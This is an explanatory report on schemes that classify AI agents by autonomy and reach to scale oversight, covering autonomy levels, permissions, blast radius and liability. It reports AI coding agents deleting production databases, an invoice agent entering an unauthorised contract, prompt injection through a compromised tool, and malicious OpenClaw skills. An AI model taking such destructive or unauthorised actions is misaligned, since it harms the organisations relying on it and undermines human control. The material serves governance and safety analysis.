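# Classifying AI agents by autonomy and reach to allocate oversight proportionately

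## What is being classified, and why not oversee every agent alike?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. Tools are ordinary software that the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. These agents differ widely in how much they do before a person checks their work and in how much damage they can do. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore proposed sorting agents into tiers, each with a fixed set of oversight duties.

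The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. The difference matters in practice because a system that falls outside the definition also falls outside the tiers.

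### From a model's text to an effect in the world

A language model produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle it runs. The software waits for an event, which may be a message, a call from another program or a timer. It then gathers the context (instructions, earlier conversation, stored memory and descriptions of the tools) and passes it to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to produce the next step. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its step limit.

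A coding agent repairing a failing test reads the test, edits a file, runs the test, gets an error and edits again. During this cycle, the model may produce a command that deletes a database table. The command's effect depends on the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the tool presents to the database. If they give access to a throwaway copy, the command wastes a few seconds, but if they give access to the live production database that customers depend on, it destroys the company's records. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

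Classification should apply to the deployed configuration, which is the model plus its tools, permissions and setting. A ranking of models by capability cannot separate a harmless deployment from a dangerous one when both run the same model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* makes the same point by dividing an agent into four layers (model, harness, tools and environment), and notes that most policy discussion centres on the model. The same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

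An agent's documented configuration isn't enough to classify it either. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on a person's own device and takes instructions through chat apps. Its developers designed it to work locally and to ask before running risky commands. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification paper with OpenClaw as its case study, reports that Microsoft found most users let it approve whole types of action automatically, and that live checks in late March 2026 found about 500,000 internet-facing copies. Classifying OpenClaw from its design documents would have put a large share of those copies in the wrong class.

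The running example is a coding agent that uses the same model in three configurations. In configuration A, a developer starts the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot affect other systems. In configuration B, the agent works on a staging server, a test copy of the live system that several colleagues share, and must stop at an approval gate, where it waits for permission before acting. In configuration C, it runs on a timer every night with production credentials.

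### Autonomy, reach and five dimensions

Autonomy is how much an agent does between points at which a person decides, approves or can intervene. Reach is everything the agent's actions can affect, given its connections and privileges. An agent can easily have a lot of one and little of the other. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives examples from software engineering. An agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change one, has a good deal of autonomy and little reach. Another agent browses the web and modifies files, which gives it a lot of reach, but it has little autonomy because a person approves each step.

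Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The autonomy that people actually grant an agent is more useful for sorting deployments. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats this permitted level as separate from capability and set by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. Several published scales grade autonomy in levels, and frameworks such as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) use such a scale when assigning risk tiers.

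Five dimensions recur in the proposals. Initiation mode is what starts the agent's work: a person's request, a schedule, an event, or the agent itself. It matters mainly because a person who has just started an agent is probably still at their desk. Deployment locus is where the agent runs, whether on a user's device, an organisation's server or a vendor's cloud. The locus affects which files the agent can easily reach and who can shut it down.

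Connectivity covers the outside systems, data sources and other agents that the agent can exchange information with. Incoming text can carry a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, and outgoing messages can leak data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in its workflow, gains the agent's excessive rights, and can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

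Privileges are the permissions and credentials that control what an agent may read, change, spend or delete. The same agencies say that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce, and that lapses in managing them can change a buggy agent's impact "from minor to catastrophic".

Blast radius is the most people, systems or value that one wrong action could damage. It largely follows from privileges and connectivity, so it fits awkwardly in the list. Reversibility should be considered alongside it, meaning whether somebody can undo an action's effects and how difficult or expensive that would be.

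| Dimension | A: sandbox | B: staging | C: overnight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation mode | developer's request | developer's request | schedule |
| Deployment locus | developer's laptop | organisation's server | organisation's server |
| Connectivity | none | internal test systems | live systems and outside services |
| Privileges | files in the sandbox | change the staging copy | change and delete live data |
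| Blast radius | one developer's afternoon | a team's working day | every customer |

The three configurations in the table fall on a single scale from safe to dangerous, but some other agents don't. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an agent that works almost entirely alone but can only read. The paper rates this agent's risk of consequential wrong action as minimal, even under strict compliance rules, because it cannot alter any system of record. That rating is right for deletion and payment but less obviously right for secrecy, since an agent that reads customer files and also sends queries to outside services can leak the files without changing a record.

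### What oversight consists of, and what it costs

Oversight takes several forms, most of which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using together. Approval requires a person to authorise an action before the agent takes it. Monitoring involves watching the agent as it works, with a way to interrupt it. Testing involves checking for failures before release and again after changes, while auditing involves reviewing the logs afterwards. Registration puts each agent on a list, so that an organisation can refuse access to unlisted agents. Liability determines who is responsible for damage. It doesn't directly stop any action, but it gives the responsible party a reason to pay for the other forms of oversight.

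Oversight takes money, staff time and, scarcest of all, attention. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that it causes alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. Anthropic reports a similar problem among its own customers, who sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions.

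Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's API. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person (an upper bound, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none). Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person approving every call would review about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. The sample covers one provider, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to test for and undo, so the ratio could be quite different in finance or medicine.

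Users seem to adjust their oversight on their own as they gain experience. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newcomers switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and so has an interest in that conclusion, but IMDA, which sells none, also worries about approval fatigue.

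### Proportionality and its two errors

Proportionality is the principle that oversight duties should grow with the harm an agent can be expected to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that identical standards for qualitatively different agents produce "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps", because the duties are too heavy for harmless agents or too light for dangerous ones. The principle is older than agents, and they point out that the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST both try to match safeguards to an AI system's level of risk. Reid and colleagues apply the principle to single failures, arguing that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments because the loss differs.

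Dayos, an enterprise automation company whose case IMDA describes, applied this principle to its internal IT requests. Its staff scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to data mappings, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The last 10% includes production deployments and security changes, which the agent does not handle. Dayos sorted tasks, so the same agent works under two levels of oversight depending on the ticket, which is a finer distinction than assigning each agent to a single tier.

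There is a reasonable case for overseeing every agent alike. Under one strict rule, no agent can be misclassified, and operators gain nothing by describing an agent as less risky than it is. But reviewers have limited attention. A reviewer who has approved 124 harmless requests is poorly placed to read the 125th carefully, so heavy duties on harmless agents can lead to light scrutiny of dangerous ones. Classifying agents is worthwhile only if the resulting mistakes do less harm than this loss of scrutiny, and whether they do is an empirical question.

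### Expected harm in three factors

A simple decomposition shows what the dimensions are for:

expected harm = frequency of wrong actions × chance that nobody stops them in time × loss when they take effect

IMDA uses the standard two-factor formula for risk, likelihood times impact, and lists autonomy, task complexity and exposure to external systems under likelihood. It is worth splitting likelihood into the chance that an agent proposes a wrong action and the chance that the action goes through, because different measures reduce each. Better models and more testing make wrong proposals rarer. An approval gate doesn't improve the agent's proposals, but it stops some of the bad ones.

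Connectivity should affect the first factor, because prompt injections arrive through untrusted input, and the third, because damage can spread along the same connections. IMDA so lists access to external systems under both of its headings. Initiation mode and deployment locus should mostly affect the second factor, because they affect whether anyone is present and able to intervene. Privileges and blast radius belong to the third. Autonomy raises the second factor almost by definition, and IMDA expects it to raise the first too, because an agent that plans its own workflow is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure.

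On the second factor, a person may have very little time to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. The allegation against Claude Code in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* works out to more than 460 files a second. At that speed, a person who is only watching has little chance of stopping the damage, and only a gate or a missing permission would have helped.

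To illustrate the trade-offs with invented numbers, suppose the coding agent attempts ten wrong actions a month in every configuration, and that nine in ten of them go unstopped without a gate and one in ten with a gate.

| Configuration | Wrong actions a month | Chance nobody stops one | Average loss (dollars) | Expected harm a month (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, no gate | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 18 |
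| B, with gate | 10 | 0.1 | 300 | 300 |
| C, no gate | 10 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| C, with gate | 10 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| C, no gate, no right to delete | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 900 |

If the agent takes 3,000 actions a month and each approval takes 20 seconds, a gate takes nearly 17 hours of someone's time, which costs about 1,000 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. In the sandbox, the gate reduces losses from 18 dollars to 2. On the overnight runs, it reduces them by 40,000 dollars, so omitting the gate there is a far more expensive mistake than adding one in the sandbox. On these numbers, removing the agent's permission to delete does even better, and it lets the agent keep working while everyone is asleep, which a gate would not.

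Multiplying averages gives an exact result only if large and small mistakes are equally likely to get through. A gate that reliably catches deletions but misses typing errors does better than its average suggests. An average loss can also include a rare disaster. A loss of 5,000 dollars per wrong action could mean that 999 in a thousand cost nothing and one destroys a database worth five million. Configuration C would then run for about nine years, on average, before anything happened, and until then its record would look as clean as the sandbox's. This is a good reason to define blast radius by the worst case. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a risk-scoring proposal with examples from finance, likewise bases its impact score on the maximum potential harm of an incorrect or manipulated output, from 1 for pure information retrieval to 10 for unconfirmed write access to a trading system.

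## How do schemes grade an agent's autonomy?

Autonomy mainly affects the middle factor in the expected-harm formula, the chance that nobody stops a wrong action in time. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-level scale of autonomy in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person makes every decision. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action and leaves the person time to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. If the person is asleep, a level 6 computer therefore goes ahead with an action that a level 5 computer would hold for approval.

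Several schemes for agents borrow from one for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise before building their own scale. At level 2, the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car handles everything under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. The scale measures how attentive a person must be and where the car may drive itself, but not what it could damage. That omission matters little for cars, which weigh about the same at every level, but agents vary far more, from those that can edit a scratch file to those that can edit the payroll.

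### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by what its design leaves for the user to do. It illustrates all five levels with one agent, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. In each case, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and offers to complete the code when the user starts plotting a dataset. It executes nothing until the user invokes it or approves a suggestion. Microsoft Copilot is an example. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people trying to learn a skill.

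At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyzes the data. Both write in a shared document, and the user can take over any of the agent's work at any point. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, is at this level.

At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and the user may be unable to edit the output or take control. The user can still pause the agent, comment and request changes. The agent periodically asks for the user's knowledge or preferences, such as which part of the literature deserves a closer look. Google's Gemini Deep Research works this way.

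At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An L3 agent might ask what the final report should look like, whereas an L4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject it. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, is an example of an L4 agent.

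At L5 the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for tasks where user intervention demonstrably makes the result worse and for closed environments that keep the consequences from reaching the outside world.

Although the user's role at L4 is called "approver", an approval gate doesn't by itself show that an agent is at L4. L1 agents also need approval before they act, but for every action in a plan that the user made, whereas L4 agents need it only for a few exceptions in a plan that they made. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that scales of this kind don't reflect how demanding the approver's job is. An approver has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of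 a long plan and everything the agent has already done, and the requests can be harder to judge when there are fewer of them.

The difference between L4 and L5 can also be very small. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval poses a similar risk to an L5 agent that needs no approval.

### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. A model that does very well on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every step, while a weak one can run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. If they are right, nobody has to accept more autonomy just because models have improved.

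Some usage data supports schemes that grade autonomy separately from capability. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas each new model should have produced a jump if capability alone determined autonomy. The evidence is modest, since the number of users and the kinds of task were also changing.

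The separation holds best where ordinary software enforces it, because a gate in the harness stops the agent whatever the model produces. But an L4 agent is supposed to contact the user before consequential actions. If the model decides which actions are consequential, the level depends on the model's judgement, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy has no reason to request approval before wiping it, so for that command an L4 agent behaves like an L5 agent.

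A deployed agent's autonomy depends partly on the developer's decisions, partly on the user's settings and partly on the model's behavior, including how often it stops to ask the user something. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

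The evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose also fits poorly with their claim. A tester first runs the agent without help and rates it L5 if it passes. If it fails, the tester adds user involvement until it passes. The result is the least help the agent needs, which is closer to a measure of capability than of design.

### Three more dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5. At A.2 the agent automates a range of tasks, but a person must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in all others. At A.5 it works without oversight or control. They propose stronger supervision at higher levels, from periodic review at A.1 to continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent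 at A.4.

They then add three dimensions, because autonomy is a poor guide to consequences. Efficacy is the agent's power to change its environment. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly (GC.1) to generating new goals without limit (GC.5). The more complex the goal, the harder it is for people to check whether the agent is pursuing it correctly. Generality runs from a single task (G.1) to every human cognitive task (G.5), and it affects whether rules for one sector are enough.

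Efficacy has the most developed scoring. An agent that can only observe gets E.0. For any other agent, the published matrix reduces to a sum:

efficacy = impact (constrained 1, intermediate 2, comprehensive 3) + environment (simulated 0, mediated 1, physical 2)

Complete control of a simulation therefore scores E.3, the same as a constrained effect on the physical world. That equivalence is doubtful, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as a starting heuristic. The list of environments is a larger problem for coding agents. In a "mediated" environment, a person has to turn the agent's output into a real effect, and in a "physical" one, the agent handles tangible objects. An agent can delete live customer records without a person's help and without handling anything tangible, so it has no proper place in the matrix.

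| Dimension | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | A.3 | A.2 |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | E.1 | E.2 |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.2 | GC.3 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.1 | G.3 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles describe older systems, but they make a good case for grading dimensions besides autonomy. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy level as a language model that can operate a computer. A regulator who knew only the autonomy level would have to supervise them identically.

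Translating between scales is unreliable too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, included only agents with at least A.3 autonomy and treated this as equivalent to L2. But an A.3 system does most of the work alone and turns to a person for critical decisions. That person sounds more like a consultant or approver than L2's collaborator, who shares the planning. Feng also helped write the document that sets out the five roles, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the mismatch.

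### Using levels to decide who pays

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, uses autonomy levels to assign liability. Its model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for how the car drives in self-driving mode, and responsibility falls on the manufacturer or software developer. A 2018 act protects users from civil claims. Insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever could have prevented the accident.

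Interface proposes the same principle for agents, with five levels based on how broad the agent's functions are, who controls when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools. At the low levels, the user is in charge and mostly liable. At the high levels, liability moves towards the developers, including the model's maker and the companies that build the software around it. The brief is inconsistent about where this change happens, since responsibility starts to shift at level 3 in its summary, but users remain liable through level 3 in its main text. Level 3 covers agents with explicit control points, such as approval for payments, so the discrepancy affects a common design.

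A good economic argument for the scheme is that developers who bear more of the cost at level 5 have a reason to sell level 3 or 4 agents with working controls. Interface also recognises a moral hazard, since users who expect to escape liability may deploy a very autonomous agent carelessly. It therefore keeps users responsible for choosing and overseeing the agent.

The brief acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. British law requires the authorities to approve a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but an agent's user has no such assurance, which makes it harder to say that choosing the product was reasonable. Also, no self-driving cars were in use on British roads when the brief came out in April 2025, so nobody knew whether the liability rules worked even for cars.

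An autonomy scale can be cruder when it is used to assign liability than when it is used for approval or monitoring. A court accounts for the extent of the damage separately, when it sets compensation, so the autonomy level only has to help decide who pays. An organisation choosing safeguards before anything has gone wrong can't correct for a crude scale in this way.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

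Many scales do not distinguish what a system can do from what its operator permits. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by engineers at ExxonMobil, gives each its own five-point scale. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) describes technical ability, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) describes what the organisation authorises.

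| Level | Person's part | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | hands on | one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| A2 | instructions on | recommend, while people carry everything out |
| A3 | eyes on | act in several steps under supervision, with approval, reversibility or mitigation |
| A4 | mind on | pursue a goal within fixed limits, including by irreversible actions |
| A5 | mind off | run operations under policies that people set in advance |

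Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which limits the autonomy it can have. A system at capability level C3, for example, can get autonomy level A3 at most. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower autonomy level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the application.

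ExxonMobil has used the scheme on two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its component agents are C3, but together they can diagnose a fault and launch a repair from a single request, so reviewers rated the whole system C4. The company limits it to A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), because nobody can correct the size of equipment once it is down a well. *Separating Capability from Permission* gives no error rates for either system and no comparison with other settings, so the cases show how to use the scheme but don't show that it prevents harm.

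The ceiling makes sense for open-ended work but is questionable for narrow, harmless jobs, because it prevents a C2 agent from doing them alone, which Feng and colleagues would permit. The ExxonMobil engineers themselves write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table.

### Should anyone build the top level?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the software prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses a branch of the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

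The paper argues that each level transfers control from people to the system, and considers how this affects fourteen values. It finds that for some, such as assistance and efficiency, the benefits can grow along with the risks, while for privacy, safety and security, risk increases. The mechanism is clearest for security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block communication with third parties, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create a breach that they did not foresee. The paper identifies many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit at the top level, so it recommends semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and only people comparing different warning systems found the error.

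The finding that risk rises with autonomy is based on a review of literature and products, not on measurements of harm. The top level also has two definitions. In the table of levels, it is any agent that creates and executes new code, which includes practically every coding agent, even one in a sealed sandbox. The main text adds the condition that the agent can do so "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes a coding agent in a working sandbox. A ban on the top level is much easier to defend under the narrower definition, but it would cover far fewer agents.

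A good reply accepts that the top level is dangerous but disputes the remedy. The danger comes from lost control combined with reach, and containment can remove the reach. That is why Feng and colleagues accept L5 in closed environments, and why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are aligned and limited. Human control may also not be available in the form the recommendation requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of having an agent.

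The later paper by Mitchell and colleagues unintentionally strengthens this reply. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. If so, a semi-autonomous agent with an exhausted approver may in effect be unsupervised. They conclude that developers and employers should support overseers better, for instance with enforced breaks or deliberate errors that test whether a reviewer is still paying attention. That is sensible, but it means the 2025 recommendation depends on oversight being effective.

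Earned autonomy has its own problem, because a record of reliability is weak evidence about rare disasters. The overnight coding agent could run for about nine years before it destroyed a database. Mitchell and her co-authors therefore still have the stronger argument about agents with broad reach and irreversible actions, though the reply to them succeeds for contained agents.

### The coding agent on two scales

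We need a few more details to place the three configurations of the coding agent. Suppose that in A the developer can watch and stop the agent but not steer it, in B the agent plans its own work between approvals, and in C people read the logs in the morning.

| Configuration | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed Autonomy Level (*Separating Capability from Permission*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
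| A: sandbox | L5, observer | A3, eyes on |
| B: staging | L4, approver | A3, eyes on |
| C: overnight | L5, observer | A4, mind on |

An agent that a person watches without steering is at the highest level of the user-role scale but the middle of the Allowed Autonomy Level. The user-role scale groups the sandbox with the overnight run because a person has equally little to do in both. The Allowed Autonomy Level groups the sandbox with the staging server because A3 permits unapproved actions that someone can reverse, and anyone can reset a sandbox. On the invented figures used earlier, the expected harm without a gate was $18 a month in the sandbox and $45,000 a month in the overnight run, so the second grouping is far more useful for allocating oversight. Feng and colleagues would not rely on the level alone either, since their proposed certificates apply to an agent in a particular environment.

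The Allowed Autonomy Level gives this better result because it includes some reach in a scale that is nominally about autonomy. An organisation that also scores reversibility separately would count it twice. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels puts all three configurations at the top because the agent writes and runs code in each.

### What one number leaves out

None of these scales consistently records how an agent is started. A1 requires a person to call the agent, but an A4 agent could start from a request or a timer. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent, so an L2 "collaborator" or L4 "approver" may be software, with no person involved. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an account of coding agents by Osmani, a software practitioner, treats orchestration as a separate axis. At the high end, a coordinating agent continuously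 takes work from a schedule or an issue tracker, and people step in only when something fails. Staufer and colleagues include background execution and event triggers among the reasons that browser agents carry higher risk.

Time between checks can differ widely within a single autonomy level. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, while the longest exceeded 45 minutes. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, about sixty times as many accumulate in the longest stretch as in the median one before anyone has a natural occasion to look. Counting actions between checks would be better than counting minutes, because a faster model does more in each minute and an agent can erase a database in nine seconds.

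The largest omission from these schemes is what the agent can access or change. Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. The ratings are a model's estimates, and some of the actions were probably simulated, but more autonomous actions are clearly not always riskier. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk, so an organisation that allocated oversight by autonomy alone would supervise meeting reminders more closely than access to medical records.

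## How do schemes describe what an agent can reach?

Many schemes try to describe an agent's reach, which autonomy levels mostly leave out, but they divide it up differently. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, reviewed frameworks from Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and others and found no industry consensus on how to classify agents. An assessor can determine most of an agent's reach from its configuration files, permission settings and logs, though assessing blast radius and reversibility also requires judgement.

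### What starts the agent

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes, which it illustrates with a meeting scheduler. In Scope 1, a person asks the agent to find free times, and it can only read calendars. In Scope 2, it proposes a time and needs approval before it sends invitations. In Scope 3, a person starts it and it books the meeting without further approval. In Scope 4, it starts without a person's request. It finds in meeting notes that the participants agreed to meet next week, checks their calendars and sends the invitations.

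An assessor identifies the initiation mode by checking what calls the agent, which may be a chat window, a timer or a rule that fires when an email arrives. A timer mostly raises the chance that nobody is watching. An event trigger can also let outsiders start the agent. If an agent runs whenever a support email arrives, anyone with an email account can start it at any hour. AWS's scheme puts both timers and event triggers in Scope 4. It also has no obvious place for a scheduled agent that only reads, because Scope 1 requires a person to start the agent and Scope 4 assumes that the agent can act.

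### Where the agent runs, and the case of OpenClaw

*ASTELD* has four categories of deployment. A D1 agent runs on the user's device, with access to local files. A D2 agent runs on a server the user manages, a D3 agent runs in a vendor's cloud, and a D4 agent is part of an application a developer has written. The assessor also needs to know which account the agent runs under and who else can connect to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that an agent on a local machine may still use a remote model, so prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may go to the model's provider.

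Where an agent runs affects what it can reach. According to *ASTELD*, OpenClaw runs as one continuous program with the full privileges of the account that started it, usually the user's main login. It can therefore open or delete anything the user can. It also stores passwords and access keys in an unencrypted file.

OpenClaw's design treated any connection from the same machine as legitimate, including those made by web pages in the user's browser. One flaw exempted local connections from the limit on repeated attempts, so a malicious page could keep guessing until it got in and then take over the agent. The user only had to visit the page. Later releases tightened these checks. Many people also expose OpenClaw to the internet, often through a configuration mistake. Of the roughly 500,000 internet-facing copies, more than 15,000 had known flaws that would let an outsider run code on the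 machine.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes a program with limited built-in security controls that can take in untrusted text, download and run outside code, and act with whatever credentials it has. *ASTELD* reports that Microsoft advises running it in a dedicated virtual machine and giving it credentials with few privileges. The same software can then reach far less, even if the virtual machine is on the same laptop.

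A vendor's cloud isn't automatically safer. OpenAI says that responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate often shifts to the vendor, which may well be better at it. But IMDA counts an outside operator as a factor that raises the likelihood of harm, because the organisation may have less visibility and control. The locus is most useful for helping an assessor decide what to check next, and I don't expect D1 to D4 to work as a scale of risk.

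### What the agent can connect to

IMDA distinguishes between an agent's connections to internal systems, to external systems, and to sandboxes that cannot affect any other system. An agent's list of tools gives more detail. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 publicly available tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The paper also separates tools for constrained environments, such as a tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from tools for unconstrained ones, such as a web browser.

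Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents called the tools, so the figures are a rough guide to what agents do.

That growth makes tool lists less informative. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or code that has an access key. An assessor who sees no Drive tool on the list could easily conclude that the agent can't open the files. For a general-purpose tool, the credentials and network restrictions are a much better guide to reach than the tool's name.

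An agent's tool list can also change after the assessment. OpenClaw users add "skills", packages of instructions and code, from an open marketplace where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. *ASTELD* reports that an initial audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that later reports put the total at 1,184. Some tricked users into installing software that steals passwords. Reid and colleagues include the systems an agent can communicate with in its "action space". When these are other agents, one agent's tool list doesn't show what they might do together.

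### What it may change, how much, and whether anyone can undo it

An agent's credentials often permit more than its job requires. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment system may accept the payment because the vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

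*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, records an agent's permissions in an "operating envelope". The envelope lists permitted and prohibited actions for particular accounts, data, tools and counterparties, and sets time and resource limits and conditions for revoking permission. *AI-GRACE* also assigns a level of authorised independence, but states that this level does not measure risk.

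A written envelope restricts an agent only if software enforces it. An assessor should check permissions at the database or payment system itself, because the agent's instructions show only what somebody asked it to do. For OpenClaw, IMDA advises enforcing approvals through system-level controls where possible, since the agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. IMDA also recommends attempting disallowed actions before deployment to see whether they fail.

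An agent's privileges can cause harm even when it does exactly what someone asks. If an agent can open the payroll and a junior employee can't, the employee may be able to get the figures by asking the agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and AWS gives preventing it as a reason to manage identities carefully at every scope.

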